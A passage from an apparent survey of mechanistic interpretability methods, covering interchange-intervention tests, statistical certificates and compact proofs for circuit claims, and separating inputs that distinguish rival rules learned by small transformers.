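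Their other case was a claim that researchers had taken seriously. It came from a benchmark and held that Llama-3.1-8B uses a carry variable when it adds two-digit numbers, but searches using rotations had not found one. Adding 27 and 64 requires a carry, while adding 18 and 11 does not. If Llama uses a carry variable, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Such swaps succeeded with the freer map, most often in layer 20. An investigator who stopped there might have reported that Llama does column addition.

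Sutter, Yao and colleagues then moved prompts to points throughout the two-dimensional space found with the map and recorded how the answers changed. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular subjects lay in the region that produced singular verbs, and plural subjects in the region that produced plural ones. For the supposed carry, sums with a carry differed from sums without one along one diagonal, but the answers changed by ten along the other.

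They also removed both dimensions from layer 20. Accuracy on two-digit addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. So addition hardly depends on the supposed carry. In another experiment, they could make the same discriminative direction change answers by amounts other than ten, which we wouldn't expect of a real carry. Feucht and colleagues' results add to the doubt, because if Llama adds in layer 18 here too, a carry in layer 20 would come too late to affect the sum.

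This is strong evidence against the carry that DAS found, but it does not rule out a carry elsewhere. The model might store a carry nonlinearly, and other components can sometimes compensate when an investigator removes a component that matters. The definition of a parasite is also incomplete, because it requires the two directions to be causally unrelated and nobody has a precise test for this. Sutter, Yao and colleagues offer conditions they think are generally sufficient, such as the directions representing unrelated facts about the data. Gender and verb number clearly meet that condition, but many pairs of concepts inside a language model will be harder to judge.

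### Several explanations can pass

Sometimes nothing in a network favors one explanation over others. Suppose three hidden units each copy a bit $x$, and the network outputs 1 if at least one of them is on. An investigator tests each set of units as a possible circuit by setting the remaining units to zero. Every non-empty set reproduces the network's answers, so seven circuits pass. Choosing the smallest still leaves three interchangeable circuits of one unit each.

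Interchange interventions are more discriminating here. If the first unit alone holds $x$, changing it from 1 to 0 should change the answer to 0. But the other two units are still on, so the answer remains 1. The claim predicts the right answer for the other three combinations of base and source, so its IIA is 75%. Only intervening on all three units together gives an IIA of 100%.

Maxime Méloux and colleagues examined this problem, which statisticians call *non-identifiability*, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, exhaustive searches of toy networks found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, even in networks with random weights. Requiring circuits to be both faithful and minimal still left many incompatible ones. Interchange interventions do not always remove the ambiguity either, since two contradictory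 explanations can both have a high IIA. Wu and colleagues point out that even the tiny copying network can be read as copying its input in two ways, much as $x - x + x$ can.

Some researchers take a pragmatic view: an explanation is a tool for predicting and controlling the network, so it doesn't have to be the only good one. This is reasonable for steering a model's answers. It is less helpful for checking whether the network runs the intended algorithm, because rival explanations may disagree about inputs that nobody has tried. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a pragmatic position, but accepts that identifying the one true algorithm requires evidence that rules out the alternatives.

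An investigator can address this by also testing the most plausible rivals, using swaps where their predictions differ. One rival to the nesting check accepts a bracket string if the counts are equal and the first symbol is an opening bracket. Let the base be `()`, and suppose a direction holds either "the depth fell below zero" or "the first symbol is a closing bracket". Copying that direction from `)(` can't show which one it holds, because both claims predict "reject". If it is copied from `())(` instead, the nesting check predicts "reject" and the rival predicts "accept". Leaving out such swaps can only increase the number of explanations that fit the results perfectly.

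### Find where the explanation works

An intermediate score, such as 78%, could mean that the claim is slightly wrong everywhere or entirely right on some inputs and wrong on others. Li, Tan and colleagues developed a method to distinguish these cases. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to compute "($A$ and $B$) or $C$", where each letter stands for a comparison between two of the input symbols. They trained it only on inputs and answers, without specifying the intermediate steps, and it reached 99.7% accuracy.

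They deliberately started with a crude claim, that a certain part of layer 7 already held the final answer. DAS gave this claim an IIA of about 78%. They then diagnosed the errors as follows:

1. Keep only inputs that the model answers correctly, so that its own mistakes do not count against the explanation.
2. Draw a graph with one node per input, and link two inputs if swaps in both directions give the predicted answers.
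3. Find a large group of inputs in which at least 98% of the pairs have links.
4. Train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to the group.

For most inputs in the group, "$A$ and $B$" was false. The final answer on those inputs is $C$, so a place that holds only $C$ appears to hold the answer. Most inputs outside the group had "$A$ and $B$" true.

Simple arithmetic supports this diagnosis. If $A$, $B$ and $C$ are independent and each true half the time, "$A$ and $B$" is true for a quarter of inputs. Suppose the chosen place holds only $C$. When the source has $C$ true, which happens half the time, the network and the claim both give "true" after the swap. When $C$ is false, they agree only if "$A$ and $B$" has the same value in the base and the source:

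$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\Big[\big(\tfrac14\big)^2 + \big(\tfrac34\big)^2\Big] \approx 0.81$$

This is close to the 78% found with DAS. A location can therefore score well above 50% even if it holds something simpler than the claimed variable.

Li, Tan and colleagues next added "$A$ and $B$" to the causal model as a separate variable. Using DAS, they found an almost perfect match for it elsewhere in layer 7 and an imperfect one in layer 5. When they repeated the diagnosis on the imperfect match, they found another missing variable, $A$, which completed the model's hierarchy of steps. Investigators can therefore use the failures of an explanation to work out how to improve it.

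An investigator can make almost any claim look good by keeping only the inputs on which it succeeds. Predicting which group new inputs will fall into guards against this, particularly when the classifier uses a property that someone can state in advance. Here, a classifier given only the truth values of $A$, $B$ and $C$ could predict the groups, and its predictions largely matched those of one that used the model's internal features. If nobody could describe or predict the boundary between the groups, that would be a reason to reject the explanation.

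### When a high score counts as evidence

An IIA score near 100% supports a claimed algorithm only to the extent that it meets these conditions:

- **The map is simple, and the investigator chose its form in advance.** If only a more flexible map succeeds, the report should give the scores for the simpler ones as well.
- **The score beats suitable baselines.** These include swapping an inactive part of the network, and repeating the whole search on untrained or partly trained copies. The number of pairs must also be large enough to keep sampling error small.
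- **The map works on new values.** For example, it should handle names or numbers that did not appear in the swaps used to train it.
- **Plausible rivals score lower.** The test must include enough swaps on which their predictions differ from those of the claimed algorithm.
- **The network uses the variable when nobody intervenes.** The direction that separates the inputs should also be the one that changes the output. Ablating it should do more damage than ablating random directions, unless there is independent evidence of a backup.
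- **The failures are described.** If the claim holds only for some inputs, the investigator should say which, and test that boundary on inputs that played no part in finding it.

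## Bound the chance that the claim is wrong

A false claim can pass by luck even when a swap test meets all these conditions, because the test uses a finite number of swaps. Investigators can use statistics to limit how often this happens, or prove a bound directly from the network's weights. Both approaches build on the guarantee that an ordinary behavioural test gives.

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 inputs at random and the network gets all of them right. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which drops to 5% when $p$ is about 0.3%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. For $n$ tests without a failure, the limit is roughly $3/n$, so it takes about three million such tests to show that the rate is below one in a million.

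The bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. On data like the bracket strings of Li and colleagues, a network that only counts brackets never fails, so the bound is correct but doesn't help identify which rule the network learned.

### How many interventions a claim needs

He and colleagues extend this reasoning to claims about mechanism, such as "swapping these three attention heads between two prompts transfers the answer more than 90% of the time". A *certificate* is a rule for deciding, after each intervention, whether there is enough evidence to assert the claim. If the claim is false, the probability of asserting it must be at most $\alpha$, however long the experiment runs.

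The number of interventions depends on how easily the data can distinguish the network from networks for which the claim is false. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,Q)$. It is the average amount of evidence that one observation from $P$ gives for $P$ over $Q$, on a logarithmic scale. Let $\theta$ be the network's mechanism, $\mathcal{F}$ the set of mechanisms that would falsify the claim, and $P^a_\theta$ the distribution of outcomes after intervention $a$. The *information distance* is

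$$D^* = \max_w \; \inf_{\theta' \in \mathcal{F}} \; \sum_a w_a \, \mathrm{KL}\big(P^a_\theta \,\Vert\, P^a_{\theta'}\big)$$

where $w_a$ is the share of trials spent on intervention $a$. In other words, the investigator picks the mixture of interventions that best separates the network from whichever falsifying mechanism is hardest to tell apart from it.

If $D^* = 0$, no amount of data can certify the claim, because some falsifying mechanism produces the same data or comes arbitrarily close. If $D^*$ is positive, a certificate that is sure to succeed eventually needs, on average, at least

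$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

interventions. Roughly speaking, when $\alpha = 0.05$ the data must become 20 times as likely under the true mechanism as under any falsifying one. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, and each intervention contributes $D^*$ towards it on average. He and colleagues prove that an investigator can approach this minimum as $\alpha$ shrinks, without knowing the mechanism in advance.

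For a claim that a success rate exceeds a threshold $\tau$, when the true rate is $q$, the distance is

$$D^* = q \log\frac{q}{\tau} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-\tau}$$

With a threshold of 0.9 and a true rate of 0.95, $D^*$ is about 0.0167, so the minimum is about 180 interventions. If the true rate is 0.91, $D^*$ falls to about 0.00057 and the minimum rises to about 5,200. Shrinking the gap between the true rate and the threshold to one-fifth of its size multiplies the minimum by about 29, because the minimum grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap. In the special case of the behavioural baseline, a true rate of 1 and a threshold of 0.997 give a minimum of about 1,000 tests.

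Limited access can reduce the distance to zero. This happens with the two networks that have identical input–output statistics, because no behavioural experiment that measures those statistics can separate them. It also happens in small parity networks with two hidden units that the investigator cannot record. Each hidden unit has a fidelity between 0 (it ignores its inputs) and 1 (it never makes an error). He et al. prove that recordings of the other units, however long, depend only on the product of the two fidelities. Fidelities of 0.8 and 0.4 therefore produce the same recordings as 0.64 and 0.5. Setting one hidden unit directly, even once, can distinguish the two pairs.

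### Equal accuracy, different circuit sizes

Certifying the size of a circuit can take a lot of computation. He et al. define circuit size as the smallest number of components that, when swapped, transfer the answer more often than a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 90%, their 30 equally accurate parity networks have circuits of two to four units.

They also compared OpenAI's GPT-2 Small with five models of the same architecture, which other researchers had trained with one recipe but different random seeds. All six models completed sentences like the one about Mary and John with at least 98.9% accuracy.

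| Model | Heads needed at 90% | Success rate of that set | Heads needed at 95% | Median interventions to certify the 90% claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3 | 90.5% | 4 | 93,916 |
| Seed 21 | 2 | 96.3% | 2 | 528 |
| Seed 49 | 2 | 90.7% | 3 | 43,756 |
| Seed 81 | 2 | 97.5% | 2 | 391 |
| Seed 343 | 2 | 90.5% | 3 | 72,728 |
| Seed 777 | 2 | 95.6% | 2 | 656 |

Seeds 81 and 343 both have two-head circuits at the 90% threshold, but certifying the claim takes almost 200 times as much work for seed 343, because its best pair of heads barely passes the threshold. Both seeds require several times the theoretical minimum amount of work. Across the recurrent networks and the GPT-2 models, certification took 3.5 to 19 times the minimum.

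The table is weaker evidence that the seeds learned different algorithms. Raising the threshold to 95% separates them into two groups because the best pair succeeds about 91% of the time in two seeds and about 96% in the other three. In all five, the best pair consists of one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10. The seeds may well share an algorithm and differ only in how much those two heads contribute.

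Researchers ordinarily run every candidate circuit on a batch of prompts and report whether any circuit passed. He and colleagues measured how often this gives a false pass when the best circuit's true success rate is 89.5%, just below the 90% threshold. It gave a false pass 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. This is mostly sampling error, since such a circuit will score above 90% on more than a third of random batches of 100 prompts. The certificates gave no false passes in 3,600 simulated audits.

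### "Some small circuit suffices" and "no smaller one does"

To state a circuit's exact size, an investigator must establish two claims, one of which is that some set of, say, three heads is enough. A single example proves this, so the investigator can concentrate on the most promising candidate. He et al. average the evidence over candidate sets, so the number of interventions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Multiplying the evidence, as a test of the whole list of candidates would, required 5 to 143 times as many interventions in the GPT-2 models.

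The other claim, that no smaller set is enough, requires ruling out every smaller set. In Qwen2.5 0.5B, a language model with 336 attention heads, 100 interventions certified that three heads were enough to transfer the name of a country's capital. Ruling out each head on its own took 800 interventions, and ruling out all 56,280 pairs took 114,148.

This takes about two interventions per pair. A pair that succeeds at least 90% of the time would fail twice in a row at most 1% of the time, so two failures are usually enough to rule it out. The investigator doesn't need to tighten the 5% error limit when testing many pairs, because the overall claim is false only if some pair does suffice, and the chance of wrongly ruling out that pair is at most 5%.

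He and colleagues tried this on seven instruction-tuned language models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters. They searched for promising sets of heads, ran a pilot study, and recorded each claim and the number of interventions they expected it to need before the live test. They then certified 220 of 223 claims that a small set of heads was enough, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range 89% of the time. There were up to $10^{26}$ possible sets, but the size of the search hardly mattered because they counted only evidence collected after the search had proposed a set.

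The pilot had already selected claims that looked true, so the success rate of 220 out of 223 does not mean that most claims about circuits are true. The 5% limit applies to each claim separately, so some of the 220 could be wrong. He et al. checked for such errors by testing every certified set on new prompts, and all passed.

Some of the resulting circuit sizes are exact. Three Qwen2.5 models recall capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model needs two attention heads and the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter models need three. These sizes concern only where the answer passes through the network at the last token, so they don't show how the network found the capital.

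### Error bars for a given explanation

Often an investigator already has an explanation and wants to know how accurately the tests have measured its fit. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, addresses this by first fixing which average the test is supposed to estimate. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be a distribution of inputs and $\Pi$ a distribution of interventions. The *interventional fidelity* of the explanation is

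$$F = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; i \sim \Pi}\big[\,d(\text{network's output},\ \text{explanation's output})\,\big]$$

where $d$ measures disagreement from 0 to 1. The two distributions are part of the claim. For example, swapping each variable with probability 0.1 tests mild changes to the network, while swapping each with probability 0.5 tests much more severe ones. An explanation can have a high fidelity in the first case and a low one in the second.

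If the investigator fixes the number of tests in advance, a standard inequality gives a margin of error $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$ from

$$n \ge \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

tests. A margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 18,400. But investigators often look at results as they arrive and stop when the score seems good enough, which makes the ordinary interval invalid. Asiaee replaces it with a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that all contain the true value at once with probability at least 95%. One can then stop at any time.

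The version of this method that needs fewer tests works like a series of bets. For each possible average $m$, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the true average is different. If $m$ is correct, the bets are fair and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The investigator can therefore rule out every $m$ for which the gambler reaches 20. This works quickly when the scores vary little, and it cut the number of tests by a factor of 10 to 30 in Asiaee's experiments on digit classifiers and GPT-2 Small.

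Investigators may also want to test swaps that seem likely to fail more often than $\Pi$ would. Suppose one kind of swap makes up 10% of $\Pi$, and the investigator draws half the tests from $\Pi$ and half from that kind alone. That kind then makes up 55% of the tests. To keep the average correct for $\Pi$, the investigator gives each of those results a weight of $0.1/0.55$, or about 0.18, and every other result a weight of 2. Sampling this way may find failures sooner, but the larger weights can widen the margin of error.

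Asiaee's method applies to a single supplied explanation, whereas the certificates from He and colleagues also cover claims that a circuit exists or that no smaller circuit exists. Both methods count swaps, so neither can give certainty about swaps that nobody ran.

### Use an explanation to shorten a proof

For a small network, one can prove a claim about every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for transformers with one attention head and no MLP, which take four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Running such a transformer on all of the about 16.8 million possible inputs proves its accuracy, but a shorter proof has to use some knowledge of how the network works.

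The proofs consist of a program that computes a lower bound on accuracy from the weights and an argument that the bound is valid for any weights. The length of a proof is roughly the program's running time. If the explanation behind the program is wrong, the bound is still valid but weak.

The explanation is that the attention head gives about 3.4 times as much weight to a number as to the number just below it, then copies whatever it attends to. Gross and colleagues confirmed this pattern in 151 networks with different seeds and tried 102 ways of turning the explanation into a proof.

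| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three values | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Avoid checking all those combinations | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder treatment of sums | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The second proof works because attention takes a weighted average. The right answer for the input (5, 9, 20, 7) is 20. If the network answers 20 for both (5, 5, 20, 7) and (9, 9, 20, 7), it must also answer 20 for (5, 9, 20, 7). The program therefore needs to consider only the largest number, the last number and one other value at a time. It also allows for the worst order of the numbers and reuses tables of intermediate results.

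The third proof also uses the fact that the attention weights depend very little on the last number. The program can group all values well below the maximum and assume the worst of them occurs. Gross and colleagues call this *pessimal ablation*. Ordinary ablation might replace an unexplained part with its average value, but a proof has to use the part's worst possible value.

Sums show how this loses accuracy. Suppose the program needs the smallest possible value of $f(x,y) + g(y,z)$ but has no time to try every combination of $x$, $y$ and $z$. It can find the minimum of each part separately:

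$$\min_{x,y,z}\,\big[f(x,y)+g(y,z)\big] \;\ge\; \min_{x,y} f(x,y) + \min_{y,z} g(y,z)$$

If $f$ is 10 when $y=0$ and 0 when $y=1$, and $g$ is the reverse, the true minimum of $f+g$ is 10. The separate minima add up to 0 because they use different values of $y$. The program can avoid this by averaging $g$ over $z$ and moving the average into the first search, which then finds 10. This loses very little when $g$ depends mainly on $y$, and it accounts for the difference between the last two rows of the table.

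Even with such tricks, shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds. But among proofs of the same length, the bounds were tighter for networks that fitted the explanation better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes judging explanations in general by both the tightness of the bound, which reflects how accurate the explanation is, and the length of the proof, which reflects how simple it is. For these networks, the proofs are mainly useful for judging explanations, since anyone could find a network's accuracy by running it on every input.

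### Why the bounds become useless

The main obstacle is small errors that have no known pattern. In the transformers that Gross and colleagues studied, one simple pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next-largest component, accounts for nearly all of the attention scores. But the scores come from multiplying several matrices, and one way to shorten the proof is to simplify each matrix separately and assume that the leftover errors combine in the worst possible way. That approach gave an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the true error, and the resulting accuracy bound was worthless.

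Similarly, a hundred errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but a proof that doesn't account for the signs must allow for 100. More layers give errors more chances to compound, so this problem is likely to be much worse in language models. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why the errors cancel. They suggest giving up worst-case proof and developing heuristic guarantees about what typically happens.

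These transformers had no MLP layers, which add another difficulty. In modular addition, researchers had either described the Clock algorithm without explaining how the MLP carries out its part, or listed the MLP's output for every input, which makes the explanation as long as the thing it explains. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) treats the MLP as performing numerical integration. Each neuron contributes roughly one thin strip of the area under a curve, and the total approximates an integral with a known formula. This bounds the model's error in linear time, without listing every input.

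### A proof that separates two explanations

Compact proofs have also helped with the dispute over how networks combine permutations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks with one hidden layer on the 120 permutations of five objects. They compared the coset explanation with their own fuller account, in which groups of neurons represent sets of vectors that the permutations rearrange.

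Their verifier builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It then calculates the margin by which the right answer's logit exceeds the largest other logit in the idealised network, and the most that the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones. If the margin is larger than this possible difference, the real network must also give the right answer. Because their explanation has a symmetry, the verifier needs to run the idealised network only once to find the margin for all 14,400 pairs of permutations.

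This took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for running every pair, and it proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. Each bound was close to either 100% or 0%. In many of the networks with a bound of 0%, the failed proofs led Wu and colleagues to specific departures from their account, such as missing neurons, that they might otherwise have overlooked.

The coset explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this is only weak evidence against it, because their conversion of the explanation into a proof may have been too pessimistic. A tight bound is much stronger evidence for an explanation. Wu and colleagues also repeated interventions that earlier researchers had used to support the coset explanation, but on a network where it could not be true. The results pointed in the same direction as before, so in this case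 the interventions could not distinguish a true explanation from a false one.

### Circuits with provable guarantees

A proof can also cover a limited region of inputs. Programs called *neural network verifiers* take a network, a region of inputs and a forbidden kind of output, and try to prove that the output never occurs in that region. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use one to check circuits. They place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, give both the same input, and use the verifier to check whether their outputs can differ by more than a set amount anywhere in the region.

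They tested this on small image classifiers, where the region contained every slight alteration of certain images. Ordinary circuit discovery checks only sampled images, and its circuits stayed within the limit throughout the region in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. The new method guarantees this for every circuit it returns. Its circuits were slightly larger, averaging 15.8 neurons instead of 12.6 for handwritten digits, but finding one took 3 to 50 minutes, compared with less than a second for the ordinary method.

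Circuits found by setting all other components of the network to zero or to their averages often failed when those components took other values possible within the region. Hadad and colleagues can also certify a circuit against all of those values.

They also show why removing components one at a time may not produce the smallest circuit. Suppose a network should output the bit $x_2$, and a circuit has three components that hold $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$. The circuit outputs 1 when an odd number of its components are 1, so the two copies of $x_1$ cancel. Removing any one component breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of $x_1$ leaves a smaller circuit that works. Hadad and colleagues prove that one-at-a-time removal cannot leave components that could be removed together if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. Certifying both kinds of robustness together guarantees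 this property, under certain conditions on the permitted values. Even then, a different circuit elsewhere in the network might be smaller.

Current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models, so for language models the statistical methods are the practical choice.

### Correct guarantees for a misnamed variable

A guarantee can be valid even if the investigator has misunderstood what a variable represents. With enough swaps, a certificate could confirm that a parasite feature controls the answer, because swapping it does change the answer. Similarly, a million successful swaps would not correct the name of the supposed carry in Llama. A tight, short proof is harder to obtain from a false explanation, because the explanation has to match the weights closely. But the proof uses only the mathematical structure, so renaming a variable changes none of the bounds.

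Each guarantee also applies only to its stated set of inputs. The proofs for the four-number task do not cover lists of five numbers, and the certified image circuits may fail on an image unlike any at the centre of a region.

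## Test inputs on which the rival rules disagree

Investigators have to run a network on inputs that no proof or certificate covers to find out what it does on them. The most informative tests use separating inputs, on which the rival rules disagree. If investigators first predict the network's answers from its internals, the test also shows how well they understand the network.

Such a test has five steps:

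1. Write down the intended algorithm and every plausible rival that fits the training data.
2. For each pair of rules, find inputs on which the two give different answers.
3. Keep these inputs out of the training data.
4. Study the trained network on ordinary inputs, and record which rule it will probably follow on the new ones.
5. Run the separating inputs and compare the answers, one by one, with what each rule predicts.

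Training on inputs where the rival rules disagree would favour the intended algorithm. But a network can memorise the answer to any input it has trained on, so designers who train on some of these inputs need to hold back others of a different kind for testing.

### Choose the inputs

Two bracket strings are enough to tell three rules apart:

| Rule for accepting a string | `)(` | `())(` |
|---|---|---|
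| The counts are equal | accept | accept |
| The brackets nest properly | reject | reject |
| The first symbol is an opening bracket | reject | accept |

Either string alone can't separate all the rules, because two of them give the same result on it. A network that accepted `)(` and rejected `())(` would be following a rule that isn't on the list.

A network could reject both strings without checking nesting. For example, it could accept a string exactly when the counts are equal, the first symbol is an opening bracket and the last is a closing one. That rule fits every training string and rejects both test strings. The shortest string that it wrongly accepts is `())(()`.

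For images or text, investigators can search by computer for inputs on which the rival rules disagree. *Controversial stimuli* (2019), a paper on models of human vision, proposes scoring each input by how strongly two candidate models disagree about it, then adjusting the input to raise the score. The search doesn't need correct labels. An adversarial example, which is an input altered to make a network err, may not distinguish the models because it may fool both in the same way.

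*Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) shows the benefit of searching for inputs on which models disagree. It compares six models of how people judge the similarity of faces. Random and systematically sampled pairs of faces could not identify a best model, but pairs optimised to make the models disagree did, and a second optimised set identified the same model.

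Testers also have to decide how far test inputs should be from the training data. The philosopher Saul Kripke imagined an operation called "quus", which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Someone who has only added smaller numbers can't show from those sums which operation they were following. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning* (2026) applies this puzzle to neural networks. It reports that models trained on addition were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed at longer ones. It also cites experiments in which small transformers tolerated a slight change in the distribution of numbers but failed after a larger one. A benchmark that differs only slightly from the training data can therefore make a network look more general than it is.

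### What 270 networks learned

Li and colleagues trained their bracket classifiers with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and weight decay of 0, 0.001 or 0.01. They trained each of the 18 combinations with five sets of starting weights and three orderings of the data, for a total of 270 networks. The training data consisted of 200,000 different strings, each shown five times. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings.

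The separating set contained 1,000 strings with equal counts but improper nesting. A network that checks nesting should reject all of them, and one that only counts should accept them all.

| Layers | Networks | Accepted all separating strings | Followed the first symbol | Rejected at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 18 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 0 | 13 |

Li and colleagues found the unexpected first-symbol rule by comparing the networks' answers string by string, which showed that 18 networks gave nearly identical answers. Those networks rejected about 55% of the strings because about 55% began with a closing bracket. Anyone who looked only at the overall rejection rate would probably have concluded that the networks were guessing.

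Depth had a large effect. No one-layer network learned to check nesting, which fits the C-RASP analysis, where counting needs one layer and nesting needs two. Two-layer networks leaned most towards nesting, and three-layer networks varied the most. The number of heads made no significant difference, but changing only the random seed for the starting weights or the order of the data could shift the share of rejected strings by more than 90 percentage points.

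Weight decay made the networks more alike, but the rule it favoured depended on the number of layers. It pushed networks with one or three layers towards counting and those with two layers towards nesting. All 60 one-layer networks trained with weight decay learned to count, while 18 of the 30 trained without it followed the first symbol. Designers therefore can't assume that weight decay will favour the rule they want.

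The data only partly support Li and colleagues' conclusion that networks either follow a rule or don't, with little in between. Just three networks rejected every separating string, and only 53% of the 270 settled at a rejection rate below 20% or above 80%. The networks that settled on nesting often did so long after they had mastered the training task, so testing a network as soon as its training accuracy levels off could give the wrong result.

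### A leftover from early training

The first-symbol rule alone would be only 75% accurate on ordinary strings, because it accepts all the nested strings but also half of the others. The 18 networks must therefore have used more than this rule on ordinary strings. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks contained a *vestigial circuit*, a mechanism that helps early in training and remains in the weights after it stops being useful. On their account, these networks had learned to suppress the circuit on ordinary strings but not on the separating ones.

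Two observations support this. Many one-layer networks that ended up counting had earlier gone through a period of rejecting about 55% of the separating strings. Weight decay, which tends to remove circuits a network doesn't need, also eliminated the first-symbol networks. However, the researchers could check individual answers at only five saved points in training, so some of those periods may have involved a different rule.

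A simpler description fits the same answers. The 18 networks may accept a string if the counts are equal and the first symbol is an opening bracket, a rule that is always correct on ordinary strings. In the separating set the counts are always equal, so only the first symbol affects the answer. If this description is right, the networks follow one rule everywhere and suppress nothing. Both descriptions predict the same answer for every string in either set, so we could only decide between them by examining the networks' internals.

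### Forecast the rule from ordinary inputs

Li and colleagues then asked whether they could predict which rule a network would follow without testing it on separating strings. They looked at how each attention head distributed its attention at the end of the string, where the network classifies it. In the training string `()))`, the depth after each symbol is 1, 0, −1 and −2, so the last two symbols are *violations*, positions where the depth is below zero. A head *tracks violations* on this string if it attends more to both violations than to either of the other symbols, or less to both. They call a head *hierarchical* if it tracks violations on at least 80% of the ordinary strings that contain both kinds of symbol. Such a head has no obvious use in a network that only counts.

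Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the separating strings, but only 68% of the networks that rejected more than half had such a head. Finding a hierarchical head is therefore strong evidence of nesting, while not finding one is much weaker evidence against it.

The researchers also tested their forecasts on held-out networks. They scored each predictor by its AUROC, which is how often it ranked a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

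| Predictor | New networks, familiar settings | New combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone who has already trained many networks with the same settings can make better forecasts from the settings alone than from the internals. The internals become useful when the settings are new. General statistics, such as how much attention falls on the last tenth of the string, worked at least as well as the hierarchical heads, so good forecasts did not require understanding how the network represents nesting.

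A second experiment used 79 language models that turn statements into questions. A model could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules give the right question for "the cat does chase the birds that do sing", but they differ on "the cat that doesn't sleep does purr", where the first auxiliary belongs to the clause about sleeping. All 79 models were perfect on ordinary sentences and differed essentially only in their random seeds.

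In 59 of these models, Li and colleagues found a head in the first three layers that attended to the main auxiliary just before the question began. About 76% of those 59 mostly followed the main-clause rule on separating sentences, and the published figures imply that about 40% of the other 20 did. The AUROC on held-out models was 0.76, which makes the signal useful but far from reliable for judging any single model.

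### Heads that work against the rule they predict

To test whether hierarchical heads help a network check nesting, Li and colleagues used an ablation that forced every head to attend equally to all earlier symbols. This removes any tracking of violations, but it need not destroy the rule, because transformers can check nesting with uniform attention.

The effect of ablation depended on the kind of head. *Violation-detecting heads* always attend more to violations. Ablating attention in networks with these heads made the networks accept more of the separating strings, as expected if the heads support the nesting rule. *Sign-matching heads* attend to violations only if the string ends at a negative depth, and otherwise attend to the other symbols. Ablating attention in networks with these heads made the networks reject more of the separating strings. So sign-matching heads predicted use of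 the nesting rule even though they interfered with it. The pattern was the same when the researchers ablated one head at a time or replaced attention with its average.

This comparison sorts heads by their behaviour on the separating strings. When the researchers sorted them by behaviour on ordinary strings, ablating either kind tended to weaken the nesting rule. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ordinary strings favoured violations on the separating strings. An investigator with only ordinary strings could not have identified the harmful heads.

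Ablating the heads on ordinary strings also would not have shown how much they matter. It lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points on average, but ablation had large effects on the separating strings, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.24. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks have backup circuits that work on ordinary inputs but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. An ablation that does no damage on ordinary inputs is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant.

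In the question-forming models, ablating the predictive heads changed the results on separating sentences by less than one percentage point and left accuracy on ordinary sentences perfect. Those heads predicted the rule without measurably contributing to it. Such heads may be a by-product of learning the rule, which would explain why they appear in the networks that learned it.

Tests of circuits can have a similar blind spot. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, examined circuits for the sentences about Mary and John in GPT-2 Small. With the rest of the model replaced by average values, the circuits reproduced 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. The model makes so few errors on this task that an average score barely changes when a circuit fails to reproduce them.

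Zhang and colleagues then took a circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand and added back some of the attention heads it left out. On new prompts, the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The original circuit explained the model's correct answers well but omitted much of what causes its errors. Researchers who want to predict failures should therefore check a circuit against the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

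### Causal features that predict errors

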